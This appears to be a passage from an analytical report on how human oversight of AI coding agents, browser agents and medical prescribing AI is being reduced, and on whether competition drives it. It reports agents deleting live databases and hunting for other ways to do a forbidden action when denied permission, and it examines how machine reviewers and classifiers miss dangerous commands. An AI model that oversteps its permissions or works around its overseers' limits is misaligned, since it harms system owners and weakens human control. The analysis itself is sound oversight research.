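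The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* describes Amazon's mostly technical alternative. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum level of access, and further limits depend on the task. Agents also have their own identities, so logs record that an agent acted and which engineer it acted for. Whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for any outage it causes. By contrast, employees said that in December the AI tools had the engineer's permissions.

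Brandwine also described agents that get stuck on one destructive plan, such as deleting and recreating a database they were supposed to upgrade. Kiro reportedly did something very similar. Telling such an agent that it lacks permission doesn't help much, because it looks for another way to do the same thing. Amazon got much better results by explaining why the action was forbidden. So even the technical limits depend partly on how the agent responds, and The Next Web notes that none of them is foolproof.

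The AWS division that makes Kiro has also been cutting layers of review. Its head, Swami Sivasubramanian, told GeekWire that a delay of four or five days can add as much as 10% to a team's shipping time, so he watches which decisions need his approval. Waiting would then take up about 9% of the total time, nine times the overhead that Paul Christiano thought people could tolerate. But Sivasubramanian was talking about product decisions. A colleague can approve access to a live system in minutes, so requiring that approval adds far less delay.

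Amazon set no end date when it announced mandatory peer review, and neither Brandwine nor Sivasubramanian suggested in these interviews that the requirement had ended. Their remarks are evidence that by mid-2026 Amazon was putting its effort mainly into restricted permissions and automated tests, and relying less on human approval.

Some of this was explicitly due to competition. Brandwine described balancing the risk of untested software against "the risk of falling behind". In October, a memo urged Amazon's software engineers to adopt AI as soon as possible or "risk being left behind". The memo, which appears in Terkowitz (2026), *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, also acknowledges that Amazon has sometimes measured teams by deeply flawed figures such as the number of code changes. Engineers measured this way have a reason to resent slow approvals,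 even if the company never tells them to skip any.

Not all of Amazon's leaders talk about getting rid of human review. In July, its chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, said that AI coding tools make the ability to review and fact-check code more important, according to Fortune (2026). His view is compatible with Brandwine's if people focus on fewer, larger decisions.

### Later failures in 2026

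In March, Fortune (2026) reported a failure much like Replit's. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent began destroying the live version, including the network and a database with years of course data. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not correctly distinguish real systems from duplicates that were safe to delete.

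A permission prompt would have protected Grigorev only if he had noticed that the command targeted the live site. That is hard to notice when the mistake is in the setup and the command looks like routine cleanup. Deletion protection on the live database would have worked even if no one was paying attention, which may be why engineers so often add technical limits after accidents like this.

Even users who want human approval back may struggle to keep it. A Cursor customer who reported losing a database in June insisted on approval after the loss, but Cursor's design made it hard to keep.

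Companies can't correct a problem until somebody notices the losses. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that Amazon overspent by $1.8 million on an AI coding project that used Claude, and nobody noticed for nearly five months. People notice within minutes when an outage stops customers from paying, but wasted computing can continue until someone reads the bill, and badly structured code can go unnoticed even longer.

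Human approval does not always prevent outages either. In November 2026, seven organisations had major failures within five days, including Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded departures nationwide for over four hours. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, accepts Microsoft's statement that AI agents played no part in its outage and argues that people had designed, written and reviewed the systems that failed. Microsoft traced its outage to a bug in a July software fix. The bug caused no trouble for over three months, until a certain kind of load triggered it. A company that has had such failures under human review may reasonably doubt that more of the same review is the right response to an agent's mistakes.

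### The cases nobody hears about

Public incidents are a tiny and unusual sample. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a finding that four in five organisations have had outages as a result of AI code. Even if the true share is half that, thousands of companies must have had such an outage, and almost none has published an account of what it changed afterwards. People inside one company can also disagree about whether AI code caused an outage, as they apparently did at Amazon.

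Companies that loosen their controls and suffer no harm are even harder to find. Suppose 1,000 companies drop an approval step. Twenty have a serious failure, reporters learn of five, and four of those five restore the approval step. People following the news would conclude that 80% of companies restore human approval. The true figure could be as low as 0.4%, because the 980 companies without a failure had no reason to reconsider and reporters had no reason to cover them. A few companies, such as Intercom and Vercel, do publish their results, but a company is much more likely to write about dropping review if it went well.

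Some of the missing cases would count against the objection. In the same example, the other fifteen companies with failures might all have restored approval without telling anyone, which would raise the true figure to 1.9%. A company that sells AI has good reason to keep this quiet. Amazon sells Kiro, and it would be bad publicity if its own engineers needed extra human approval to use AI safely. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* pointed out that Amazon published two posts "correcting" the Financial Times within three weeks. If Amazon did tighten human approval in March, the public knows only because somebody leaked the documents.

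For a better test, researchers could choose a sample of companies before anything goes wrong and record every few months which actions need a person's approval. The software that manages code and permissions already stores most of this information, so companies could supply it without much work. The researchers could then compare the companies that had a failure with those that didn't, and check whether any restored approval requirements were still in place a year later.

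## Deployments where law or company policy keeps a person in the decision

Programmers who are tired of permission prompts can usually turn them off, and a company that finds code review too slow can change its own policy. Other agents work under rules that their users cannot change, because a regulator, a legislature or an employer's administrator set them. These cases help show whether human approval is removed because of competition or because users find it annoying. If approval disappears under these rules too, someone who never had to answer the prompts removed it, and often had to explain why in public.

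### Utah's prescribing pilots

American law normally requires a licensed person to authorise a prescription. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules like this for one company. Officials call this a regulatory sandbox, which is unrelated to the software sandboxes that confine coding agents.

In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI in Utah to issue first-time prescriptions for acne. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. After that, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily, up to the 500th patient by the count in Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. From then on, a physician checks a sample every week. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the second stage as covering 500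 patients, which could extend it to the 600th.)

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for medical AI. An important boundary separates AI that prepares an order for a person to authorise from AI that acts without authorisation for that case. Nolla starts acting without that authorisation at patient 101. Later reviews may correct a mistake, but only after the prescription has gone out.

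The AI may treat only adults whose acne is not severe, and may prescribe only creams and other topical products. It works from pictures of the face and structured clinical data, and must choose from treatment pathways approved in advance. A wrong choice would rarely be dangerous, though some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy.

Utah's earlier programme, with Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers only renewals. The agreement lists 192 medicines, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The AI may renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, but it may not start a treatment, change one or handle controlled substances. It must pass complex cases to a physician.

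| | Doctronic, from January 2026 | Nolla, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renewing a prescription for a chronic condition | Issuing a first prescription or a refill for acne |
| Medicines | 192, including drugs for diabetes and blood pressure | Topical acne treatments |
| Physician approves beforehand | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
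| After that | A random sample | A weekly sample |
| Price | $4 per renewal | From $4.99 a month |

Some of the medicines Doctronic renews can do more harm than an acne cream, even though renewing a prescription sounds safer than issuing a new one. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in a newsletter on medical AI, points out that some of these medicines need blood tests to be used safely. It cites researchers who found nothing in public materials to show that the AI can see a patient's laboratory results.

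### Erosion or a planned reduction

Utah agreed to the pilots' stages before the first patient signed up, whereas Claude Code users loosened their settings gradually. Doctronic must show consistent safety in one phase before the next begins, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state can change or cancel the pilot. For a similar pilot, the department set thresholds of more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

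Nolla cannot loosen its plan alone, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties, including two state agencies, to sign any change. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, which has no expiry date, the waiver ends after 12 months, and the ordinary rule then returns unless the state extends the waiver.

Human approval has so far lasted longer than the plan suggested. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a licensed practitioner still authorised every Doctronic request in November, ten months after the launch. This may be due more to a shortage of customers than to caution. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and its AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count towards the threshold of 250, at most two groups of medicines could have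 reached it.

Doctronic reports that its AI agreed with physicians 97% of the time. Claude Code users also approve 97% of permission prompts, often without reading them, but the physicians evidently did read the renewals they reviewed. In 13 of those renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. That is more than 2% if only the renewals the AI completed were reviewed, or about 0.6% if all requests were. While a physician must approve each renewal first, physicians can catch such mistakes before they reach a pharmacy, but in the final phase they would not see most of them.

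Nolla's first stage is short given the evidence it has to provide. If physicians find no dangerous prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be about 0.6%. Nolla's approval stage is less than half as long as Doctronic's for a single group of medicines, even though Nolla diagnoses and treats new patients, which is harder than renewing prescriptions as Doctronic does. Nolla's drugs are milder, which justifies some of this difference.

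The people judging the results also have ties to the companies. Doctronic's physicians review its renewals, and Nolla's chief medical adviser belongs to the team overseeing its pilot. Nonalgorithmic reports that the state is checking Doctronic's figures, but with ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Officials refused the next day, saying a physician was reviewing every refill. That was a reasonable answer at the time, but the pilot is meant to end that review, and the answer will no longer apply once it does.

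The Utah pilots are therefore a planned reduction in human oversight, and the first threshold has held. The reduction is properly tested only if the state would stop a company with mediocre results, and the state has not yet had to make that decision in any pilot.

### Utah's draft definition of meaningful review

On 24 November, Utah's AI office published draft legislation that would define what counts as human review of medical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and have the authority to change or reject it.

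Under the draft, checking only a sample of outputs would not qualify, nor would checking an output after it has reached the patient, so Nolla's second and third stages would both fail. The draft also rules out arrangements in which the output goes ahead unless a clinician intervenes, or in which the clinician has too many outputs or too little time to judge each one. Many of the cursory reviews that Anthropic's engineers gave pull requests before the company automated the process would have failed a similar test.

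Under the draft, AI that acts without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary state agreement. Patients could also sue whoever controls such a system, including its developer, for malpractice. That would give companies more reason to keep checks that prevent expensive mistakes. Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic. Utah's agreement with Nolla bars the company from limiting its liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

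The draft has no bill number yet, and the office describes it as "not set in stone". If it passes in a similar form, Utah will have made human review harder to weaken while still testing how to operate without it.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, the category to which most of the Act's duties apply. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

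Article 14 does not generally require an AI system to wait for human approval. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses can be exempt. For most other high-risk systems, a competent person with a stop button could be enough. The article mainly protects the power to interrupt a system and undo its actions. These are the least burdensome forms of oversight, and the objection was never that they would disappear.

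Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. Annex III of the Act lists uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the list also includes assessing a person's creditworthiness. Annex III covers an agent built to rank job applicants but normally not one that repairs a login page.

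Ordinary coding agents therefore mostly fall outside Article 14. The article could apply if a company used one to evaluate its programmers' performance, or as a safety component in running a power grid. But it would not have stopped Anthropic, OpenAI or Cursor from replacing permission prompts with machine reviewers.

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules, which include Article 14, were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved that date to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

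### What administrators can switch off

Like a regulator, a company's administrators can limit what employees let agents do without approval. In Claude Code, administrators can fix the default permission mode for the whole organisation, turn off auto mode and disable bypass mode. OpenAI's sample configuration bars its own employees from running Codex with full access.

Administrators have a reason to keep requiring approval even after the programmers who sit through the prompts have lost patience, because an administrator may have to explain a deleted database to the board.

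Vendors have partly deferred to their business customers. Anthropic gave administrators of Enterprise, API and cloud accounts about six weeks to review Claude Code's new default before applying it to most of those customers. After that, a company that wanted to keep the approval prompts had to select them. GitHub goes further and still leaves AI approval of pull requests off until a customer turns it on.

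Companies can also use the same controls to remove human approval faster than employees would themselves. According to Anthropic, Garner Health used them to set auto mode for its whole staff and no longer depends on lists of permitted commands compiled by hand.

No vendor appears to have published how many organisations use these controls to keep human approval. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, so no administrator had blocked it in those sessions, but the figure doesn't separate companies from individuals. The August announcement names four customers that run auto mode and none that turned it off, as one would expect in a vendor's announcement. The share of Enterprise organisations that set Manual as their default after the September switch would be more useful, because keeping it by then took a deliberate decision.

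### Whether competition loosens the rules

Supporters of the competitiveness objection can reply that law only delays the loss of human approval, because governments compete for business too. On this view, a country or state that requires human approval slows its companies down, so it comes under pressure to relax the rule or lose business to other places.

Competition may have contributed to the EU's postponement. The European Commission, quoted by The Decoder, called the result "innovation-friendly", as a government worried about falling behind might. But key technical standards were also not ready, the law firm Cooley explains, so companies could not be sure how to show that they complied. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in the same Decoder article, considered the original date practically impossible to meet and the delay inevitable.

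Missing standards would have justified a delay even if Europe had no rivals in AI, so the new date is weak evidence of competitive pressure. The rest of the law doesn't look like a general retreat either. Cooley says the law leaves the Act's structure in place, and it adds bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A second postponement in 2027, after the standards are ready, would be much better evidence of competitive pressure.

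However, a delay can weaken a rule even when no one intends it to. Anthropic took six months to move auto mode from an optional preview to the default on almost every plan, while the EU postponed its oversight rules for Annex III uses by 16 months, to December 2027. By then, companies may have built their products and staffing around much less human involvement, which could make the requirement more expensive to meet than it would have been in 2026.

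Utah officials mostly gave reasons that would apply even without competition. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* cites clinicians' workload, more reliable refills and better access to care. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the proposal interested him as a public health problem and as a way to use health workers efficiently. However, Doctronic, which had a commercial interest, started the process by bringing him the idea.

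States show some signs of rivalry. In Utah Policy's *Utah and Doctronic announce groundbreaking partnership for AI prescription medication renewals*, the senator behind the waiver law spoke of lowering costs and fostering innovation "as we lead the nation". Arizona, Delaware and Texas have set up similar programmes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Newsweek's Tanner that technology companies facing 50 sets of rules may decide that smaller states are "not worth it". A small state that believed this would have a reason to offer looser rules.

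Other states have resisted. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, promotes a model law that would license AI to diagnose and prescribe without supervision of each case. A company would automatically receive a provisional licence if the state did not decide on its application within 90 days. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa this year. If the objection were right about how strongly states compete, at least one of the two should have passed the law.

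The price of a renewal puts more direct pressure on human approval. If a physician costs $150 an hour, Doctronic's $4 fee covers 96 seconds of physician time and leaves nothing for the rest of the service. The company can absorb that loss on a few hundred renewals but could hardly do so on a million. It would have to raise the price or stop having a physician review each renewal. Raising the price would be harder because Utah has already authorised a second refill service, August AI.

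## What the cases share, and whether competition explains them

People gave up some human approval in nearly all of the seven cases, but who did so and why varied a good deal.

| Case | Form of oversight | Before and after | Who made the change | Reason given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Approving each action | Prompts for edits and most commands; now a classifier decides by default | Anthropic, after many users had turned prompts off themselves | Approval fatigue | The classifier stopped 89% of dangerous test commands, paid testers 13.6% |
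| Rival coding agents | Approving each action | Prompts; now a machine reviewer, by default in Cursor and optional in Codex | Vendors, partly at users' request | Fatigue, and longer uninterrupted work | Fewer interruptions, though some Cursor users lost prompts they wanted |
| Code review at Anthropic and OpenAI | Reviewing the finished result | People approved every change; on the Claude Code team, none, one or two now do, depending on risk. OpenAI's practice is unclear | Engineering teams | More code than people can read | A smaller share of changes reverted at Anthropic, but probably more in total |
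| Code review elsewhere | Reviewing the finished result | Some companies now let AI approve low-risk changes. Public projects review more of agents' work than in 2025 | Companies and projects | Review delayed releases | Few reverts in company trials, and signs of shallower review |
| Browser and computer agents | Approving actions, and watching | Mandatory watching and most routine approvals went; confirmation of payments stayed | OpenAI and Anthropic | Users can leave the agent working | No published data on the errors users catch |
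| Production failures | Approving access to live systems | AWS made peer review mandatory; Replit added a technical limit | The companies, after a loss | Preventing a repeat | One clear case of restored approval, of unknown duration |
| Law and company policy | Approving each decision | Utah plans to go from approving every prescription to checking samples | Regulators and companies | Access to care, clinicians' workload | A person still authorised every Doctronic renewal in November 2026 |

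### Which forms of oversight shrank

Human approval of each action shrank more than any other form of oversight. Anthropic took about six months to turn its automated reviewer from an optional preview into the default for almost every new Claude Code session. Approval prompts remain mainly for actions that spend money, permanently destroy something or affect someone's health, and where an administrator or regulator requires them.

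Many people often approve some of the remaining prompts without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Although 63% said they require approval or a warning before risky actions, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully review most or all of an agent's code. Respondents were describing their own habits, so the true shares who approve actions without looking closely may well be higher.

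Interrupting has held up better, at least when someone is watching. In the same survey, 57% watch the agent's output and step in when needed. More step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%) than because it is about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). But OpenAI no longer requires users to watch its browser agent, and usually nobody is watching an agent that works overnight.

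Review of finished work shrank in some places and grew in others. The best long-run figures come from a single software company. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (The study doesn't name the company, so it may overlap with companies that have published their own accounts.)

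| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, even though these shares fell. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, while people were reviewing roughly 2.4 times as many and commenting on about 1.7 times as many. Human review fell behind because the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and a company can lose most of its human oversight this way without deciding to reduce it.

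The ability to undo mistakes remained and probably grew, for example at Replit and on the Claude Code team. But it slows work so little that keeping it doesn't test the objection.

### Five explanations

If competition caused these changes, they should have a different pattern from changes due to annoyance or better technology.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
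| Competition between vendors | Vendors loosen their defaults soon after a rival does |
| Competition between the firms using agents | Businesses drop approval before hobbyists do, and go furthest where managers demand more output |
| Personal convenience | People drop approval even when nobody is competing with them |
| More capable models | Approval falls after each new model, roughly in line with the error rate |
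| Better machine reviewers | Approval falls only once a reviewer exists to replace it |

**More capable models.** Release dates can't separate the effect of better models from that of growing use. Anthropic doubted that better models alone had lengthened Claude Code's longest turns, because the increase was smooth across model releases. But users don't all switch models on release day, so a smooth increase doesn't rule out a large effect from better models. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers took months to adopt each new model, so even a huge improvement would have produced a gradual curve. As a placebo test, the researchers added a fake model release to their statistics in August 2025, when no new model came out, and it appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did.

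Tracking individual reviewers over time is more informative. Yu and colleagues found that the approval rate for agents' pull requests rose by 14.5 percentage points from the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to the last. The rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date. If better agents had caused it, approval should have increased among new and experienced reviewers at the same time, so this points towards habit. Reviews also took several times longer to arrive as reviewers gained experience, which suggests that workload contributed too.

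Anthropic also argues that users give its models less freedom than the models can handle. If so, neither capability nor competition determines how much approval people stop requiring, since a firm under intense pressure would use all the autonomy available. But part of the argument compares two different kinds of measurement. METR, a research group that tests AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, METR's figure is the time a human would need, and the Claude Code figure is the agent's own running time. An agent that did five hours of human work in 40 minutes would already be using all the capability METR measured. Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff, who intervened less as Claude succeeded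 more often, but it sells agents by usage and so has an interest in telling customers to trust them more.

If competition between firms using agents were reducing oversight, the longest unattended runs should come from paid work. Yet these runs became somewhat shorter after the holidays in January 2026, and Anthropic suspects this was partly because users had returned from hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks for their employers. If so, that is evidence against this explanation, although an influx of new users in the same weeks could have caused the dip by itself.

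Auto mode also became the default for large business customers later than for individuals. This too is weak evidence, because Anthropic chose the dates and because Team customers got auto mode before individual subscribers when it was still optional.

Managers' targets are better evidence of pressure on firms. Intercom and Vercel both let AI approve code to work faster, and Amazon told its engineers about the risk of falling behind. At the company in He and colleagues' study, output rose only about 10% around the announcement of the target and much more as each developer used AI, so the target alone clearly didn't double productivity. But when output exceeded what reviewers could handle, the company chose to merge changes rather than hold them until people had read them. No other case in the record matches the competitiveness objection as closely. It is still unclear whether rivals prompted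 the target, since an ambitious technology chief can set one even if the company hasn't lost any customers.

Some of the competition may be between colleagues. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. The correlation was only 0.21, so pressure explains little of the difference between people, and the causation could go in either direction. One respondent complained that the AI added more work than it saved, but said "we are very pressured to use it".

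**Personal convenience.** People were asking Cursor for fully automatic approval in December 2024, well before any of the main vendors had released a machine reviewer. Convenience also fits the survey, in which developers rated how much freedom they give agents in 11 activities, from writing documentation to security work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings and differences between activities for only 2.1%, with the rest unexplained. If developers were weighing the risk of each activity, the activity should matter much more than that.

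Developers with more reason to worry tended to check agents' actions less carefully. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also approved most types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

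Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may affect approval more than the stakes do. The design of the agents may also play a part, because many apply one permission setting to a whole session, so a user who loosens it for documentation also loosens it for security work. The developers also had different employers, some of which surely push harder than others. The survey is good evidence that people don't match approval to risk, but it can't show how much of the difference between developers is personal taste.

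Better machine reviewers help explain why vendors made automatic approval the default, but they can't explain why users first turned off their prompts. Experienced Claude Code users were already running over 40% of sessions on full auto-approve before auto mode existed. Cursor offered YOLO mode for well over a year without making it the default for new users, and both Cursor and Anthropic made automatic approval the default only once a classifier could check the actions. Without a machine reviewer, a vendor would have had to tell customers that nothing was checking the agent by default, which is hard to sell to a company's security team.

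**Competition between vendors** probably affected the pace of these changes. Three vendors released machine reviewers within about two months, Cursor copied OpenAI's wording, and Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for its classifier ten weeks after Cursor launched a free one. But Anthropic evidently had another motive, because it gave approval fatigue as its reason for the classifier in March, before its rivals had released their reviewers. A company with no rivals would also have wanted to remove a prompt that users approve 93% of the time. No vendor has reported losing customers because its agent asked for approval too often.

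Permission prompts and code review therefore seem to need different explanations. Users dropped prompts mostly because they found them tedious, and vendors competing for those users then officially supported working without them. Human code review declined because agents wrote more code than people could read and companies preferred the extra output. Competition contributed to both changes, but much more plausibly to the decline of code review.

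### How much time human oversight takes

The objection depends on how much approval slows people down. If prompts explained the whole 25% lead in pull requests that Anthropic reports for auto mode users, they would take up 20% of working time (1 − 1/1.25), twenty times what Paul Christiano thought people could tolerate. But the users who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway. Suppose that, with the same prompts as everyone else, they would still have produced s times as many pull requests as other users. The share of time that prompts cost is then

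h = 1 − s/1.25

| Auto mode users' lead without auto mode | Share of time that prompts would cost |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 24% | 0.8% |

A lead of 24% is quite possible. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers who adopted AI early were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues. To account for this, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using it, and by 46% in total as they gained experience. For Anthropic's 25% to be entirely causal, removing prompts would have to produce about twice the initial gain from adopting AI.

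So 20% is best treated as a high guess, not a strict upper limit. Many of the users outside auto mode had also switched off most of their prompts, so someone who answered every prompt might be further behind than average.

Counting the prompts gives a rough check. Anthropic says the prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. At ten seconds each, 30 prompts take five minutes, or 1% of an eight-hour day, and 300 take 50 minutes, or about 10%. A few percent seems a reasonable guess for someone at the keyboard. Most of the other lost time probably comes from agents waiting for users who have stepped away. Nobody has published an experiment that assigns prompts at random and measures how much finished work people produce, which would settle the question.

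Code review takes more time. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their hours on it, according to research cited in *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should take over the job. The paper calls the delay an "increasingly unacceptable tax" on software teams. Its claim that agents eliminate the delay entirely is too optimistic, because Anthropic's review agent took about 20 minutes per pull request at launch.

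The figures from He and colleagues also allow an estimate of how much output the company would have had to give up to keep human review. With the same amount of reviewing, it could have kept human coverage at 89% if output had grown by a factor of 2.4 instead of 3.1, a loss of about 24%. Keeping the share of pull requests with a written comment at 39% would have meant giving up about 46%. Both estimates are rough because they assume that reviewers had no time to spare and that all pull requests take equally long to review, but they don't depend on who chose which permission mode.

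*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) goes further and argues that reviewing everything at the traditional speed would eliminate the entire benefit of coding agents, but this company's output would have grown by about two-thirds even under the stricter standard. A careful company could still have produced far more than it did before AI, while falling well behind a rival that merged everything. Whether falling behind matters depends on how much customers care about getting more software sooner.

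Extra output can also be worth less than it seems. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how AI gives reviewers more work to inspect, some of it plausible but wrong. Tired reviewers miss some of these errors, which then have to be repaired later. A company that measures only merged pull requests would count both the faulty change and its repair as output.

Machine reviewers also add overhead. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) measured the safeguards around each approval in an experimental system, such as a snapshot of the files so that a command can be undone. These safeguards added about half a second to each allowed command. An agent that ran 100 commands in an hour would spend about 1.4% of its time on them, not counting the time the reviewing model takes to decide. That is much less than a human check would take, but it already exceeds Christiano's 1%.

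The same paper estimates that Claude Code's classifier could cost up to 5.5 cents per test task, while the agent it supervised cost about a third of a cent. The classifier's actual cost may be much lower, because the estimate ignores a common discount for text that a model has already processed. But if competition can drive out human reviewers because they are expensive, it can drive out machine reviewers for the same reason. For now, Anthropic and Cursor have removed much of the incentive to drop machine reviewers by covering the cost themselves.

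### Whether a machine reviewer is still human oversight

A machine reviewer acts on a prediction of what a person would approve, as Christiano's approval-directed agent does. One could therefore argue that a user who turns on auto mode has delegated oversight rather than ended it.

A useful automated reviewer has to predict whether a person who read and understood the command would approve it. Predicting users' actual clicks isn't enough, because Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, and a reviewer that allowed everything would match them 97% of the time without protecting anyone. Anthropic's classifier seems to come much closer to that informed judgment than the paid testers did, based on how many dangerous commands each stopped. In this respect, a machine reviewer can reflect what users want better than their own clicks do.

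People also still control agents in other ways. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers kept control by giving instructions, approving plans and validating results. Many developers seem to want this kind of control. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, and 59% asked for agents whose actions they could see, limit or reverse. One developer wanted to decide exactly what an agent could touch without having to supervise every action. A good policy file and a competent classifier would come close to making that possible.

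An agent with a machine reviewer differs from Christiano's agent in important ways, however. His agent chooses whichever action its overseer would rate highest, while a machine reviewer only vetoes the worst actions proposed by an agent that may choose them on quite different principles. His overseer should also know at least as much as the agent, but Claude Code's classifier has less information because it doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic also supplies the classifier's default rules, so the overseer whose approval it predicts is partly the company that sells the agent.

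A reviewer can also share the agent's blind spots, as OpenAI's tests on Codex's code and paddo's second reviews suggested. *Shall We Approve?*, an outside test of auto mode, found harmful outcomes in 12% to 18% of tasks on one test set and 53% to 72% on another. (The ranges allow for chance.) These test sets contain far more danger than an ordinary working day, so the rates don't apply to normal use. They show that a reviewer's performance depends heavily on the kind of danger, and that the 89% in Anthropic's own study is only one measure of it.

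Accountability also gets harder. Anthropic's customers remain responsible for what Claude does, including actions that only a classifier approved. Among the developers surveyed, 46% worried about answering for code they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. Only 20% said they log or audit what their agents do, so after an accident most would struggle to reconstruct what happened.

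The most serious objection is that a reviewer's standards can drift without anyone noticing. Christiano would have his agent occasionally consult the real overseer and use the fresh human judgments to correct its predictions. When people stop reading commands and code, they stop supplying those judgments and also lose the ability to make them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes an experiment in which coding agents helped people finish an initial task but left them understanding the code less well. The advantage of those who had used an agent largely disappeared when they had to extend the program without it.

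User complaints won't correct the drift, because nearly all of them are about reviewers being too strict. Users notice at once when a reviewer blocks something harmless, but hardly ever notice when it allows something it should have blocked. In July, OpenAI reportedly withdrew a stricter set of instructions after its reviewer began refusing ordinary uploads.

When a machine reviews code, people therefore still oversee that code only if they keep checking the reviewer. Anthropic does some of this checking by auditing automated approvals, and Ona does some by requiring a named manager to approve any change to its bot's criteria. A team that requires no human approvals and audits nothing has ended human oversight of its code, however good its reviewer is.

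### Proposals to keep control by agreement

If competition does remove human approval, one company can't solve the problem by being careful. In a short talk in December 2023, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman predicted strong incentives to let AI run companies, because such companies would make decisions faster than those run by people. Militaries and governments might face the same pressure.

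Schulman proposed building a limit into the AI itself. The AI would have to get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons, benefits and drawbacks, not just click "okay", so the AI might need to teach them the background and even quiz them.

Requiring a lesson and quiz before each approval would stop people from approving actions without reading about them, but it would be slow. One five-minute lesson and quiz a day already takes about 1% of an eight-hour day, so the rule could cover only a handful of decisions. The purchase confirmations in browser agents are a much weaker version of the same idea, and they have lasted.

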